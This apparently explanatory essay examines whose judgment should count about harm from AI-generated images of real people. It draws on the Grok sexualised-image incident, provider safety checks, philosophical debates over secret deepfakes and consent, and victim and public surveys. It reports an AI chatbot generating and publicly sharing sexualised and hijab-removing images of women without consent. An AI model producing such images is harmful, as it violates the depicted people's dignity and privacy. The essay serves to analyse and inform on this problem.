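# Whose judgment should count about harm in AI-generated images of real people

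## Whose judgment is in question, and what would it mean for it to count?

An AI image generator makes a new picture from a written description, an existing photograph, or both. Many generators can show real, identifiable people in scenes that never took place, and the results can pass for photographs. Usually someone other than the person in the picture asks for it. Four parties may have a view on whether the picture does harm: the requester, who asked for it; the depicted person, whom it shows; viewers, who see it; and sometimes a community, such as a religious, ethnic or disabled group, to which the depicted person belongs. They often disagree, but the companies that offer the generators (the providers) and the legislatures that regulate them still have to settle on a rule, and any rule gives some of these judgments more weight than others, intentionally or not. The problem became widely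 known in January 2026, when, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), xAI's chatbot Grok turned out to have made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

### From request to removal

A text prompt may be enough to generate a picture of a famous person. Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its 4o generator could do this in many instances. For anyone else, the requester uploads a photo, which can be an ordinary one from social media, and describes the change. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that "nudify" or "bikinify" the person in such a photo by removing the clothing and simulating the body underneath. Until recently, someone who wanted a sexual picture of a particular person had to get hold of a real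 one or have the time and skill to fake one.

A rule can take effect when the request arrives, when the picture is ready, or when somebody complains. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how OpenAI handles the first two stages. A language model checks the request against company policy and refuses it if it violates that policy. A monitoring model then checks the text together with any uploaded photo for malicious edits. The monitor also checks the generated picture and can block it before the requester sees it. After release, the provider or the website hosting the picture can only remove it.

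OpenAI tested these checks with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Unsafe images got past every check in 1.09% of attempts with one version of the model and 1.41% with the other. An image counted as unsafe if an automated grader judged that it violated OpenAI's own policy. The low figures are evidence that the company enforces its rules. They don't show whether the people in the images would have set the same rules, because nobody asked them.

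The depicted people could not have been consulted during the checks, because only the requester and the provider's software take part before release, and the depicted person normally doesn't know that a request exists. Their first chance to object to a particular picture is a complaint after its release, when it may already have spread. The Take It Down Act, a United States law, gives platforms two days from a request to remove a non-consensual intimate image, which is a nude or sexual picture made or shared without the person's consent. One Grok picture in WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* (2026) had drawn more than 700,000 views, and users had saved it over a hundred times. Removing a picture from a platform does not delete saved copies.

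### What each party knows and stands to lose

The requester knows what the picture is for. If a rule blocks it, the requester may lose a way to amuse friends, make a political point or comfort a parent. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, argued in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that broad restrictions undervalue small moments of humour and connection by requiring people to justify them against hypothetical worst cases. Requesters with worse purposes often risk little. A covertly filmed sex video may show the abuser's flat or tattoos, but Wyss and colleagues observe that a generated one need contain nothing that points to its maker.

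Requesters may also know very little about the person they depict. Kim (2026), in *AI “grief videos” turn mourning into a $390 service in South Korea*, interviewed a man who commissioned a video of his grandfather as a gift for his father. The man was born after his grandfather died, but he wrote the grandfather's lines himself, including an apology for opposing the father's choice of career.

Depicted people know who will see the picture, what an employer or a mother will make of it, and what they themselves have promised or believe. They stand to lose most directly, because their likeness (the features, mainly the face, by which others recognise them) ties the picture to them wherever it goes. One woman whose clothes Grok had digitally removed told the BBC that she felt "dehumanised", according to Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026). But depicted people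 often do not know that the picture exists.

A viewer has little to go on besides the image. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, requires graders to assume an ordinary viewer who can read any text in the image but cannot see the prompt behind it. Such a viewer can say whether an image looks sexual, threatening or real, but not whether the person in it agreed to the edit. Most viewers risk no more than brief distress, though one who mistakes a fabricated political scene for news may form a false belief and act on it.

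A general-purpose filter may pass a picture of a disabled person that other people with the same disability would immediately recognise as demeaning. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) tested for such gaps with two communities. For each community, it took 400 prompts in which members had described how they wished to appear in everyday activities, ran them through three generators, and had disability experts inspect the 1,200 resulting images. It found a significant gap in existing detection systems. The study used experts to spare community members the offensive material, so even here others judged on the members' behalf. Pictures of just one member can lower a whole community's standing, but the community usually has to speak through an organisation whose views some members will not share.

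The provider decides which images its system will make but is seldom depicted in them, and its own stakes are mostly commercial and legal. *Just a strange pic* (2025) notes that legal liability enters into companies' safety evaluations. Jang wrote that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. That view is modest, but a company that leaves the choice to requesters is still deciding whose judgment counts, and it favors the people least likely to be harmed by the result.

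### Four requests

A student uploads a classmate's holiday photo and asks for the same picture with her in a bikini. Both are adults. The requester may call it a joke, and a stranger would probably see an unremarkable beach picture, but the classmate never posed for it and is likely to see it differently.

Suppose someone asks an AI for a realistic picture of a head of government on hands and knees, polishing an oil executive's shoes. The politician and their supporters will probably find it degrading or deceptive. Opponents will find it fair comment, and viewers may disagree about whether anyone could mistake it for a real photograph.

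When a bride asks for her dead grandmother to appear beside her in a wedding photo, her family is likely to disagree about it. An uncle, for example, might think his mother would have hated it. Outsiders disagree as well. After an Israeli bride had her late father appear at her wedding as an AI-generated hologram, David felt "a shudder of horror", while Glaser held that the bride's comfort was what mattered (*Keren David is not a fan…*).

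Men have repeatedly asked Grok to remove Muslim women's headscarves in photos. One boasted, in a post that WIRED quotes, that the tool "makes Muslim women look normal". The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a civil rights group, objected on behalf of Muslim women, and in its statement it put the word "unveil" beside harassment and the making of sexually explicit images. A non-Muslim viewer may see only a woman with brown hair. Muslims may disagree about how serious it is to remove the headscarf, and so may the women in the photos.

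### Three ways for a judgment to count

The claim that the classmate's judgment should count is ambiguous. It might mean that her opinion is evidence of how bad the picture is, just as a doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something about the illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses the term "theoretical authority" for a person whose judgments supply reasons for belief. The classmate's judgment is strong evidence of what the picture did to her but weak evidence of how a thousand strangers would read it. Better evidence can also override it, and nobody can safely assume in advance whether better-informed people will judge an image more or less harmful. In *Just a strange pic*, raters (people recruited to score images for harm) considered one image whose prompt involved a racial slur against Black people. Every non-Black rater marked it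 unsafe, while every Black rater marked it safe.

Her judgment might count instead as consent, which makes permissible something that would otherwise stay forbidden. The clearest example is medical consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how a single patient with no expertise can veto a treatment that many physicians recommend. An adult Jehovah's Witness with full mental capacity may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, even if it would save her life and her doctors think her reasons are poor. A refusal can hold even when the patient has misunderstood the facts too badly to give valid consent. If depicted people have this kind of veto, it would not matter that a panel of raters unanimously found the bikini picture harmless.

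Whether the people depicted have a veto needs an argument, because the medical veto is narrow. It protects the body and the private sphere, applies to substantial intrusions, and can give way when third parties face severe danger. Editing a photo doesn't touch anyone's body, but the bikini picture invents a view of one, so it is plainly closer to what that veto protects than the picture of the politician is. Consent also covers an act only under a particular description, so a woman who posts a holiday photo for her friends has not agreed to what a stranger's software does with it.

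Authority to set the rule is another separate matter. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a reason to keep to 55 because a legislature set it, even if they are sure that 60 would be safe. The philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguish the power to secure obedience from the right to it. A provider has the power to enforce its rule because it controls the software, but its right to decide for people who never signed up to the service is much less obvious.

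One person can hold any of these without the others. The disability experts had evidence to give, but no veto over the images and no authority over the companies' rules. A provider's policy staff write the rule but may know little about headscarves. The grandmother can no longer testify or refuse, but something she said years ago might still be binding. The law professor Choung Wan told Kim that the law should forbid an AI version of a dead person who had opposed it in life. Her relatives may have a claim that falls short of all three. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, argue that affected people should be able to seek notice, review, correction or selective removal without each holding an equal veto. That would give them standing, a recognised right to have an objection heard and answered. In their audit of 93 memorial, companion and persona services, 82 had little public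 information about how to object or obtain redress.

### Harm, wrong and offence

People who argue over whether a picture is "harmful" are often arguing about different things. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Feinberg uses a definition that many lawyers share, in which a person is harmed when someone thwarts one of that person's interests. A person has an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Nearly everyone has an interest in health and a sufficient income. Other interests, such as raising a family or keeping a good name, depend on a person's own settled aims.

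Frustrating a strong wish is not enough to harm someone. In Feinberg's example, a football fan with no bet on the match may be miserable at the result but has lost nothing in the relevant sense. By the same reasoning, someone whose joke image the software refuses to make is disappointed but, in most cases, unharmed. However, Feinberg also counts any interference with voluntary action as a harm, perhaps a trivial one, to the interest in liberty. That would include a law forbidding the picture, but arguably not a company's refusal to draw it.

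The definition also distinguishes among people other than the one depicted. A parent with a deep and lasting stake in a child's welfare is harmed when the child is, but a stranger who feels sorry for the child is not, because the stranger's own interests are unaffected. So the uncle's claim about his mother's picture may differ in kind from that of a newspaper reader who finds the whole practice ghoulish.

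The newspaper reader's reaction is offence, an unpleasant state of mind that the picture causes in someone who sees it or hears about it. A passage on offence that MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces lists disgust, shocked sensibilities, embarrassment and shame among such states. Depicted people can feel offence too, often in addition to being harmed. Offence has been an awkward basis for rules. Jang recalls that OpenAI's earlier model refused requests to make a person in a photo look heavier or more Asian, which implied that being heavy or Asian was itself offensive.

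A wrong is a breach of a duty that one person owes another. Breaking a promise wrongs the person it was made to, and spreading a lie about someone's character wrongs that person. Wrongs usually do harm, but either can occur without the other. A fair and funny picture that loses a head of government votes harms that politician's interests, but on most views of satire the requester has broken no duty. The student with the bikini picture might look at it once and delete it, leaving the classmate's friendships, work and reputation unchanged. He has still wronged her if he owed it to her not to use her likeness that way.

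## Can an image wrong someone who never learns of it?

Philosophers disagree about whether the student who makes the bikini picture, looks at it once and deletes it has wronged his classmate. Their answers determine when her judgment starts to count. If a picture can wrong her only by hurting her, she has no grounds to object until he shows it to someone. If making it already wrongs her, she has grounds to object from the moment he types the request. The answer also affects who has to act. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) points out that social media platforms can limit harm from distribution, but only the people who build and run a generator can prevent harm from making the image.

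### Harm that nobody feels

The argument that a secret picture of a classmate is harmless rests on the premise that a harm must make someone's life go worse. If she never hears about the picture and it doesn't change how other people treat her, it doesn't make her life go worse, so on this view it does her no harm.

Thomas Nagel attacked this kind of reasoning in the essay "Death" (1970), which describes a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. If only felt things can be bad for a person, this man suffers no misfortune as long as he never finds out. Nagel thought that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad, not the other way around, and that it was bad before they discovered it. The classmate could argue similarly. If she found the picture, she would be upset that the student had made it, which had happened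 before she found out.

The comparison is imperfect because the betrayed man's friendships are worth less than he believes, whereas a stranger on another continent who makes a picture of the classmate doesn't change any of her relationships. Her distress on discovering the picture also does little by itself to show that it wronged her, since many people would be distressed to discover a colleague's daydreams about them.

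Feinberg defines harm as the thwarting of an interest, which also allows for harm that nobody feels. In one of his examples, someone spreads a libel in a distant part of the country, and it damages the victim's interest in a good name even though the victim never hears of it. By the same reasoning, the picture harms the classmate if it goes round a group chat, even if nobody tells her. While only the student sees it, the classmate's reputation stays the same, so the picture harms her only if making it thwarts some other interest of hers. She may have such an interest if one of her deep and settled aims is that nobody make such pictures of her. A passing preference wouldn't be enough, just as the football fan's hopes for the match weren't.

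Feinberg's separate offence principle doesn't cover her case either. It allows the law to restrict conduct that causes serious offence, after weighing how intense and how avoidable the offence is against the value of the conduct. But offence is a state of mind, and she can't be offended by a picture she never hears of. Other people may be offended just by knowing that such pictures are made. Feinberg was wary of prohibiting conduct on that basis, because neighbours could then object to anything they imagined happening in private.

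### The pervert's dilemma

The philosopher Carl Öhman published the best-known version of the problem in 2020, and Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, restates the case. A has put photos and videos of herself online. B uses them to make a pornographic deepfake, a realistic fake produced by machine learning. B's technology guarantees that A can never find out and that nobody else can ever see the result. Öhman believed that most people would still think B had done something wrong, while admitting to having no data on the point. A philosophy blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2020), describes a similar intuitive disapproval of involuntary deepfake pornography in general. Öhman then compares B with someone who merely imagines the same scene. Three claims each look plausible, but they cannot all be true:

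1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally permissible.
3. If the deepfake is certain to stay secret, there is no morally relevant difference between making it and having the fantasy.

Öhman calls this the pervert's dilemma. Anyone who accepts the third claim must either excuse the deepfake or condemn the fantasy.

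Öhman rejects two quick arguments that a deepfake is worse than a fantasy. The first is that a deepfake takes more effort and so shows worse intent. But then an elaborate fantasy would be worse than a lazy one, and a deepfake made with a single click would be nearly innocent. The second is that a file, unlike a thought, can leak. Every real file can, but the example rules out leaks, and B still seems to have done wrong.

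The possibility of a leak still matters a great deal to anyone writing rules, because no phone or online account has B's guarantee. A provider could refuse all such requests as a precaution, much as the law forbids drunk driving even when the driver gets home safely. This would protect the depicted person from a risk, but it would not give her a veto, and the case for it would weaken if storage became more secure.

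Öhman resolves the dilemma by arguing that it leaves out too much context. Whether two things are relevantly alike depends on the purpose of the comparison. For example, a hospital that has become a school can still serve as a landmark, but it no longer helps someone who needs a doctor. Öhman finds no reason to judge the deepfake more harshly than the fantasy when the two are compared without context. But men make most of these videos, and women appear in them. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, cites a 2019 count by the cybersecurity company Deeptrace in which 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and 99% of those put a woman's face on a porn actor's body. Öhman argues that this practice helps to degrade women as a group even if no single video does, and that sexual fantasy is not a gendered practice in the same way. Öhman therefore condemns the practice but not the isolated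 case. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, also explains such images through gendered power, but places the central harm in making and circulating them without consent.

Kirkpatrick tests Öhman's solution by changing the victim to a rich, white, heterosexual Western man. Kirkpatrick expects most people to think the secret deepfake wrongs him too. If it does, gender inequality may explain why the typical case is so serious, but it can't be all that is wrong with it. Benn's complaint bears more directly on whose judgment should count. Benn says an argument about women as a group gives the woman in the video no grievance of her own, so her objection would carry no more weight than any other woman's.

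### Objections to sharing

Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins (2023) argue that people have a right against others tampering with their social identity, because they have an interest in managing their own relationships. Someone who deliberately spreads a false picture of a person violates that right. Realistic videos are especially worrying because viewers find it hard to doubt what they seem to have seen, even when they know better. But tampering requires an intention to change how others see the person, and a man who keeps a deepfake to himself may not have that intention. Story and Jenkins find making deepfakes for private use worrisome but are not convinced that it is wrong in itself.

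Regina Rini and Leah Cohen describe several less obvious injuries in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), including "illocutionary wronging". Bariach and colleagues explain this as a fake forcing a public figure to make a statement they never wanted to make, such as denying that they took part in an orgy. They extend the idea to private individuals who have to plead with platforms to remove a picture. This harm cannot arise if the person never learns of the image, because they can't feel forced to respond to it.

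Rini and Cohen also describe a form of objectification that may not depend on its subjects finding out: "frankenporn", which fuses the parts of different women into a pliable character who can't consent to anything. Bariach and colleagues hold that most harms from generated likenesses begin with distribution, but that using someone's sexual identity for another person's gratification infringes her sexual privacy as soon as the image exists. Kirkpatrick agrees that objectifying people often wrongs them but denies that it must harm them. In Öhman's example, B never meets A or talks to anyone about her, and A's life goes on exactly as before.

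But most people who make such pictures of a classmate also meet her, and the picture may affect how they treat her. Young (2026), in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, takes an example from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. The engineer Geordi La Forge asks the ship's computer to simulate a colleague, Leah Brahms, for help with a technical problem, and becomes attached to the simulation. When he later meets the real Brahms, he expects her to behave like it, so the simulation affects how he treats her before she finds the program. A vivid daydream could have the same effect, so this doesn't clearly distinguish making an image of someone from imagining her. Young's proposed right is narrower than a right against images, because it covers simulations that can hold a conversation.

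### Objections to making

De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues for a right to digital self-representation. The argument begins with Kant's principle that people should never treat others merely as means. Someone who makes a realistic fake that its subject would object to uses her for his own ends and disregards her will. De Ruiter explains why a fake face matters so much by drawing on Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that people are their bodies and do not merely have them. Others know us by our faces and voices, and a deepfake uses those to attribute to us things we would refuse to do. De Ruiter cites Kate, a deepfake victim who described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!"

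Kate had seen the video, so her reaction is strong evidence about discovered fakes but weaker evidence about secret ones. De Ruiter holds that a pornographic deepfake would wrong its target even if only she saw it, but that still assumes she sees it. Kirkpatrick reads de Ruiter's theory as an objection to spreading fakes, not to making them. But de Ruiter states the right more broadly. It forbids manipulating a person's digital likeness into realistic footage she would object to, and it doesn't mention an audience, so it seems to cover secret fakes too. The argument about how others come to know us gives little support for the right in such cases, because nobody else's view of her has changed, so the right has to rest on the Kantian premise alone.

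Benn argues more directly for a veto. A couple who have sex in a holiday flat have consented to the sex but not to the owner's hidden camera, so making a sexual image of someone requires separate consent. Benn then argues that a deepfake can be an image "of" someone in the same ways as a photograph. It may look like her, and its physical history may lead back to her through a camera. Resemblance alone is not enough. In the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example, an ant crawling in the sand happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill but has not drawn him. Resemblance is also not necessary, since a blurred photo of a woman's back is still a photo of her.

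According to Benn, editing a photo doesn't break its link to the person in it. Victorian studios slimmed their sitters' waists, and phone apps now apply filters before the user takes the picture. If the owner of the flat put a filter on his hidden-camera footage, he would still need the couple's consent. Benn admits that the link must end at some point, perhaps when only one pixel of skin tone remains from the photo, but doesn't say exactly where.

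A harmless holiday photo can become pornography through what someone adds to it or where they put it. Benn borrows a definition that counts an image as pornography if most of its intended audience can reasonably be expected to use it that way. For Benn, a bikini photo is not necessarily pornographic, but it can become so on a hard-core website. The student is the only audience for his picture, so whether he needed his classmate's consent seems to depend on what he wanted it for, which she has no way of knowing.

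A sceptic could agree that the hidden camera wronged the couple and still resist the conclusion, because the camera recorded something real and private, and that intrusion may be what wronged them. Benn replies that a loss of privacy violates someone's privacy only when it happens without consent, so consent is more basic. But Benn also accepts that a deepfake made from public photos reveals nothing about anyone's private life. Whether consent is still necessary when there is no intrusion therefore remains in dispute.

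Kirkpatrick tries to settle the question with examples of "bare wronging", in which someone breaches a duty to another person without harming any interest she has apart from that duty. A trespasser wrongs the owner even if he damages nothing, and a person who secretly breaks a promise not to photograph someone wrongs her too. Following the philosopher David Owens, Kirkpatrick explains these cases by an interest in authority, which is an interest in deciding what others may do. This authority matters to people whether or not it benefits them. On this view, we have an interest in deciding how others may use our likeness, so someone who uses software to turn a woman's features into a performance she never gave makes a decision that was hers to make.

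Kirkpatrick uses one example to challenge theories that rely on misrepresentation. Someone recreates a porn actor's published scene frame by frame with a body double and then adds the actor's face. The result shows nothing false about the actor's past and reveals nothing private. Kirkpatrick thinks it still wrongs the actor, just as a creditor would wrong a debtor by forging the debtor's signature on a cheque for the exact £50 owed.

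Kirkpatrick concedes that people who see a private deepfake as fantasy extended by technology may not share the starting intuition, and offers the theory to those who already do. The analogies are also weaker than they look, because long-established rules about who may use a house or a signature explain much of what is wrong with trespass and forgery. Whether people should have similar rights over synthetic versions of their faces is still undecided.

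### A thought, a drawing and a file

None of these theories implies that a mental image wrongs the person imagined. Öhman doesn't object to ordinary fantasies, and the rights that Benn and de Ruiter defend concern images outside the mind. Kirkpatrick adds that rules between people can't govern private thoughts, even when someone uses a yearbook photo to prompt those thoughts.

The pencil drawing is a harder case. Öhman imagines a man who draws realistic pornographic pictures of women he has seen that day and may then destroy them. Öhman judges such drawings by their social role and knows of no present-day practice that uses them to oppress women, though another society could have one. Kirkpatrick permits drawings because the artist interprets the subject through his own skill instead of feeding her features to a program. Benn's theory probably forbids a sexual drawing copied from a photograph,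 because it counts filters that make a photo look hand-drawn among the edits that preserve the link. Benn leaves open whether a sexual image made without any photo also needs consent, but suggests that someone can object if the maker meant her to be identifiable.

Image generators make these distinctions harder to defend. A generator can turn the classmate's holiday photo into a nude that looks like a pencil sketch, while an artist can paint one by hand that looks like a photograph. By Kirkpatrick's reasoning, only the generated sketch wrongs her. De Ruiter's right doesn't cover the sketch, because it isn't realistic, or the painting, because no one manipulated digital data. The classmate would probably care more about what the picture showed than about how he had made it.

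The theories differ most over the realistic file that nobody else will ever see:

| Basis of the objection | Sexual drawing kept private | Realistic sexual file kept private | What the depicted person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setback to interests | Usually harmless | Usually harmless, but may leak | That nobody share it |
| Gender inequality | Permissible in today's society | Permissible alone, objectionable as a practice | Nothing on her own behalf |
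| Tampering with social identity | Not clearly wrong | Worrying, but not clearly wrong | That nobody share it |
| Digital self-representation | Outside the right | Wrong if she would object | That nobody make a realistic fake she would object to |
| Consent to sexual images | Probably wrong if copied from a photo | Wrong without her consent | A veto over making sexual images of her |
| Authority over likeness | Permissible | Wrong without her permission | A veto over making any realistic AI simulation of her |

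The veto in the last row is very wide. Kirkpatrick allows an animator to draw an embarrassing caricature of a politician. But the realistic picture of a head of government polishing an oil executive's shoes would apparently need the politician's permission, even if it were labelled as fake, because Kirkpatrick holds that a label doesn't undo the taking of someone's likeness. A cartoonist could publish something much crueller without asking. This is a heavy restriction to accept in order to protect the classmate, and Benn avoids most of it by requiring consent only for particular uses, mainly pornography but also advertising. Even Benn suggests that politicians may have a personal objection to fake speeches.

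### When the depicted person does not mind

If the classmate found the picture and didn't mind it, the theories would again differ. A picture that loses her a job has set back her interests whether she minds or not. In Öhman's view, the classmate's attitude doesn't change what the practice does to women in general. Öhman cites a white fraternity at an American university that paid black students to pose as slaves at its annual ball. The black students had agreed, but most people on campus still thought the event showed a serious failure of respect.

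De Ruiter gives most weight to the depicted person's attitude, asking whether she would object. A deepfake may be acceptable without her express consent if the maker has no reason to expect her disapproval, but it must also not deceive viewers, and the maker must not intend harm. De Ruiter gives the example of an extremist politician whose campaign secretly orders an obviously fake recording of the politician abusing a minority, hoping to raise ethnic tensions and win votes. The politician agrees to the recording, but it is still wrong because it is intended to harm others.

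Benn and Kirkpatrick require permission, which is different from not minding. A student who correctly guesses that his classmate would laugh at an image of her still doesn't have her permission. Requiring permission seems right for a nude image but fussy for a birthday picture in which a friend puts her on the moon. Story and Jenkins can excuse harmless pictures like this because they have no social significance. Kirkpatrick would have to call the birthday picture a wrong, though perhaps a very small one.

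### Can people be mistaken about what harms them?

People know their own minds better than anyone else does, which philosophers call first-person authority. If the classmate says the picture humiliates her, a stranger who thinks it looks harmless has no good reason to doubt that she feels humiliated. She has less authority over what the picture has caused. She may believe it did no damage, although an employer saw it and quietly dropped her application. Or she may believe everyone has seen it, although the student deleted it within a minute. Server logs or a witness could show that she was wrong.

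The question of what matters in her life falls between her feelings and the facts. On Feinberg's theory she has a large say in it, because many interests depend on a person's own aims. A woman who has built her life around modesty has more at stake in a revealing picture than one who models swimwear. Still, a woman might be wrong about her own good. Nagel describes an intelligent adult who is left by a brain injury in the condition of a contented infant. He doesn't mind his state, but most people would call it a terrible misfortune. In a milder case, a woman who has come across many such pictures may stop minding them because she has given up expecting better. Outsiders should be slow to conclude this about any particular woman, since it lets them dismiss whatever she tells them.

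If the person depicted has a veto, it holds even if she is mistaken about the harm, just as a patient's refusal of treatment can. The same goes for permission. Kirkpatrick holds that a person can consent to a deepfake that will harm them, and that the maker then does them no wrong. But the decision must really be hers. Benn doubts that clicking "accept" on a website's terms could count as consent to pornography, and denies that anyone can consent to it on behalf of an unconscious adult or a child. Children can't consent for themselves either. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reject the idea that synthetic images of children are harmless because no abuse took place in front of a camera.

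A woman who doesn't know about an image of her can't report the harm or refuse the request to make it, so a rule has to supply an answer for her. De Ruiter's test requires someone to guess whether she would object, and surveys of how people regard private sexual images could improve that guess. Benn's approach requires no guess because it treats her as refusing until she consents.

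## What do depicted people report, and do others judge the harm as they do?

De Ruiter's test requires somebody to guess whether a depicted person would object to a picture. Researchers have asked victims what happened to them, asked the public how bad such pictures are, and interviewed some of the people who make them, and their findings could improve that guess. Nearly all of this work concerns sexual images, so it bears more on the classmate's bikini picture than on the politician polishing shoes or the grandmother at the wedding. Victims, men and women in the general public, and even some creators mostly agree that sexual deepfakes are harmful, but they disagree about how harmful they are and about pictures that nobody shares.

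### What victims report

The largest body of evidence comes from a mid-2023 YouGov survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, including Mexico, Poland, South Korea and the United States. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) used it to study how often people take, make or share intimate images of others without consent, or threaten to share them, and how this affects victims. Of all respondents, 22.6% had experienced at least one of these since turning 18, and 8.0% said someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. The 3,189 victims then answered questions about whichever experience had affected them most.

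Annoyance and anger were the most common feelings among victims. Given a list of possible harms, 61.4% chose at least one, and 33.4% said their mental health had suffered. Some added harms that weren't on the list, most often a loss of trust in other people. But others said they were fine with what had happened, or found it funny or flattering. One Australian man said it was army friends joking around.

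The remaining 38.6% did not necessarily all escape harm, because they include people who preferred not to answer or wrote their own answer. Of the 274 written answers the researchers coded, 74.0% described no impact. The questionnaire did not offer "no impact" as an option, so nobody knows how many victims would have chosen it. An earlier survey by Henry and colleagues, which Umbach and colleagues summarise, gives a better indication. Of its 957 victims in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, 38.9% reported neutral or positive feelings or outcomes.

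Both surveys, however, deal mainly with real images. In the ten-country survey, altered images were the least common type of abuse, and the figures for harm don't separate them from the rest. The more detailed evidence on sexual deepfakes comes from interviews. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed fifteen victims in Australia, eleven women and four men, by audio call in June 2024.

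A woman the researchers call Taylor was at work when she began getting messages about an account in her name on OnlyFans, a site best known for selling sexual content. The account mixed her own photos with pictures of her face on another woman's naked body. Poppy found out from an email with a link to a website that showed an image of her. She has never been able to identify the sender. Stella's ex-partner put her head on pornographic pictures as she was leaving him. She thought he wanted to humiliate her in front of her family and saw it as part of his wider effort to control her.

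Some of the harm came before any picture existed. Eight of the fifteen had faced a threat to make one. A friend told Zara that he could edit a photo of her, say that she had sent it to him, and pass it on without anyone knowing it was fake. A crude fake would have caused her much the same problem as a perfect one, as long as her acquaintances believed him. Lincoln refused to pay a stranger who had turned a shirtless photo from his Facebook page into a sexual one, and the stranger sent it to one of Lincoln's friends. Fifteen volunteers recruited through a company's database can't show how common such cases are, but their accounts show how much of the damage depended on who received the picture and what the sender told them, which nobody could learn from the picture alone.

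### When nobody shares the image

This research includes few cases like that of the student who keeps his picture to himself, but some respondents to the ten-country survey were in a position similar to his classmate's. A Dutch woman wrote that a man had kept all his footage of her to himself, and that she didn't think it was a problem for him to still have it. A young Mexican woman said that nothing had come out and no one knew. For these two, the harm seems to have depended on sharing, as Feinberg's account would predict.

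Other victims suffered just from the possibility that the material would be shared. A Polish woman was terrified that it would reach more people. Another Dutch woman took no action because nothing had appeared online and she believed this meant she couldn't do anything. Her inaction therefore doesn't show that she didn't mind.

These women also differ from the classmate because they knew about the pictures. A survey cannot reach a woman who doesn't know about the picture of her, so it leaves out the people philosophers disagree about. A Danish respondent wrote that it was hard not to wonder whether she had already become a victim without knowing it. There may have been no picture of her, but the existence of the technology still worried her.

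### How the public judges making, sharing and looking

The same 2023 survey asked everyone about sexual deepfakes, including the large majority who had never appeared in one (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*). Only 28.1% of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography, so the questionnaire first explained it. Respondents then rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with the statement that people shouldn't get upset if someone makes a digitally altered video of them, such as fake porn, without their permission. National averages ranged from 1.4 to 1.8, and at least half of respondents in every country strongly disagreed.

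That statement mentions making a video but not sharing it, so it is fairly close to the student's case. But many respondents probably imagined that the video would spread. In a second set of questions, respondents rated each act separately, from −2 (definitely should not be a crime) to 2 (definitely should be). On average, they rated viewing lowest of all, and they rated sharing a pornographic deepfake of an ordinary person 0.68 points higher than viewing one.

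They also treated fakes more leniently than real images, and the difference was larger for making than for sharing. Secretly filming someone scored 0.56 points above making a deepfake, while sharing a real intimate image scored 0.27 points above sharing a deepfake. This is roughly what the sceptic about Benn's hidden-camera argument would predict. On that view, secretly filming someone is worse than making a deepfake because only the camera intrudes on something private, but this difference matters less once the images are shared.

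Respondents rated paying someone for a deepfake 0.33 points worse than making one. Umbach and colleagues suggest that people see the extra effort as a sign of malice. Öhman had rejected inferring intent from effort, and the inference is of little use now that apps have made deepfakes so easy to create. The depicted person's fame hardly mattered, since paying for a deepfake of an ordinary person scored only 0.03 points higher than paying for one of a celebrity.

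People can think an act very harmful and still not want the police involved, so asking whether it should be a crime measures their view of the harm only indirectly. Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, instead had 315 people in the United States imagine that someone had made a deepfake of them without their consent. The scenarios varied what the deepfake showed, what its creator intended, and whether the person in the scenario made it, shared it or sought it out. Respondents strongly opposed making such videos and opposed sharing them even more, especially when the videos showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought them out. Flynn and colleagues, discussing this study, note that respondents who accepted the making of deepfakes most often said they saw no harm in it.

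Survey respondents also opposed non-sexual content, which fits Kirkpatrick's theory that people have authority over any realistic use of their likeness. They objected more strongly to sexual content, which fits Benn's theory that consent matters most for particular uses. Neither theory depends on the survey, but the results could help a provider choose a rule that its users will recognise as reasonable.

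Labelling a deepfake as fake does not seem to reassure people much. Umbach and colleagues report that respondents in Kugler and Pace's *Deepfake Privacy* (2021) considered it highly harmful to make and post pornographic deepfakes even when the posts said they were fake. Umbach and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people saw more harm in a deepfake that its maker shared than in one he kept for his own sexual gratification.

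A more recent experiment seems at first to contradict that last result. For *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (2025), Eaton, Scott and colleagues showed 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia one nude image each in November 2024. The images showed invented people, but participants had to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photo from social media, used an app to undress the person in it, and shared the result on the same platform. They rated the harm from making the image and from sharing it on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages for images of women were 4.17 for making and 4.22 for sharing, and those for images of men were 4.04 and 4.07.

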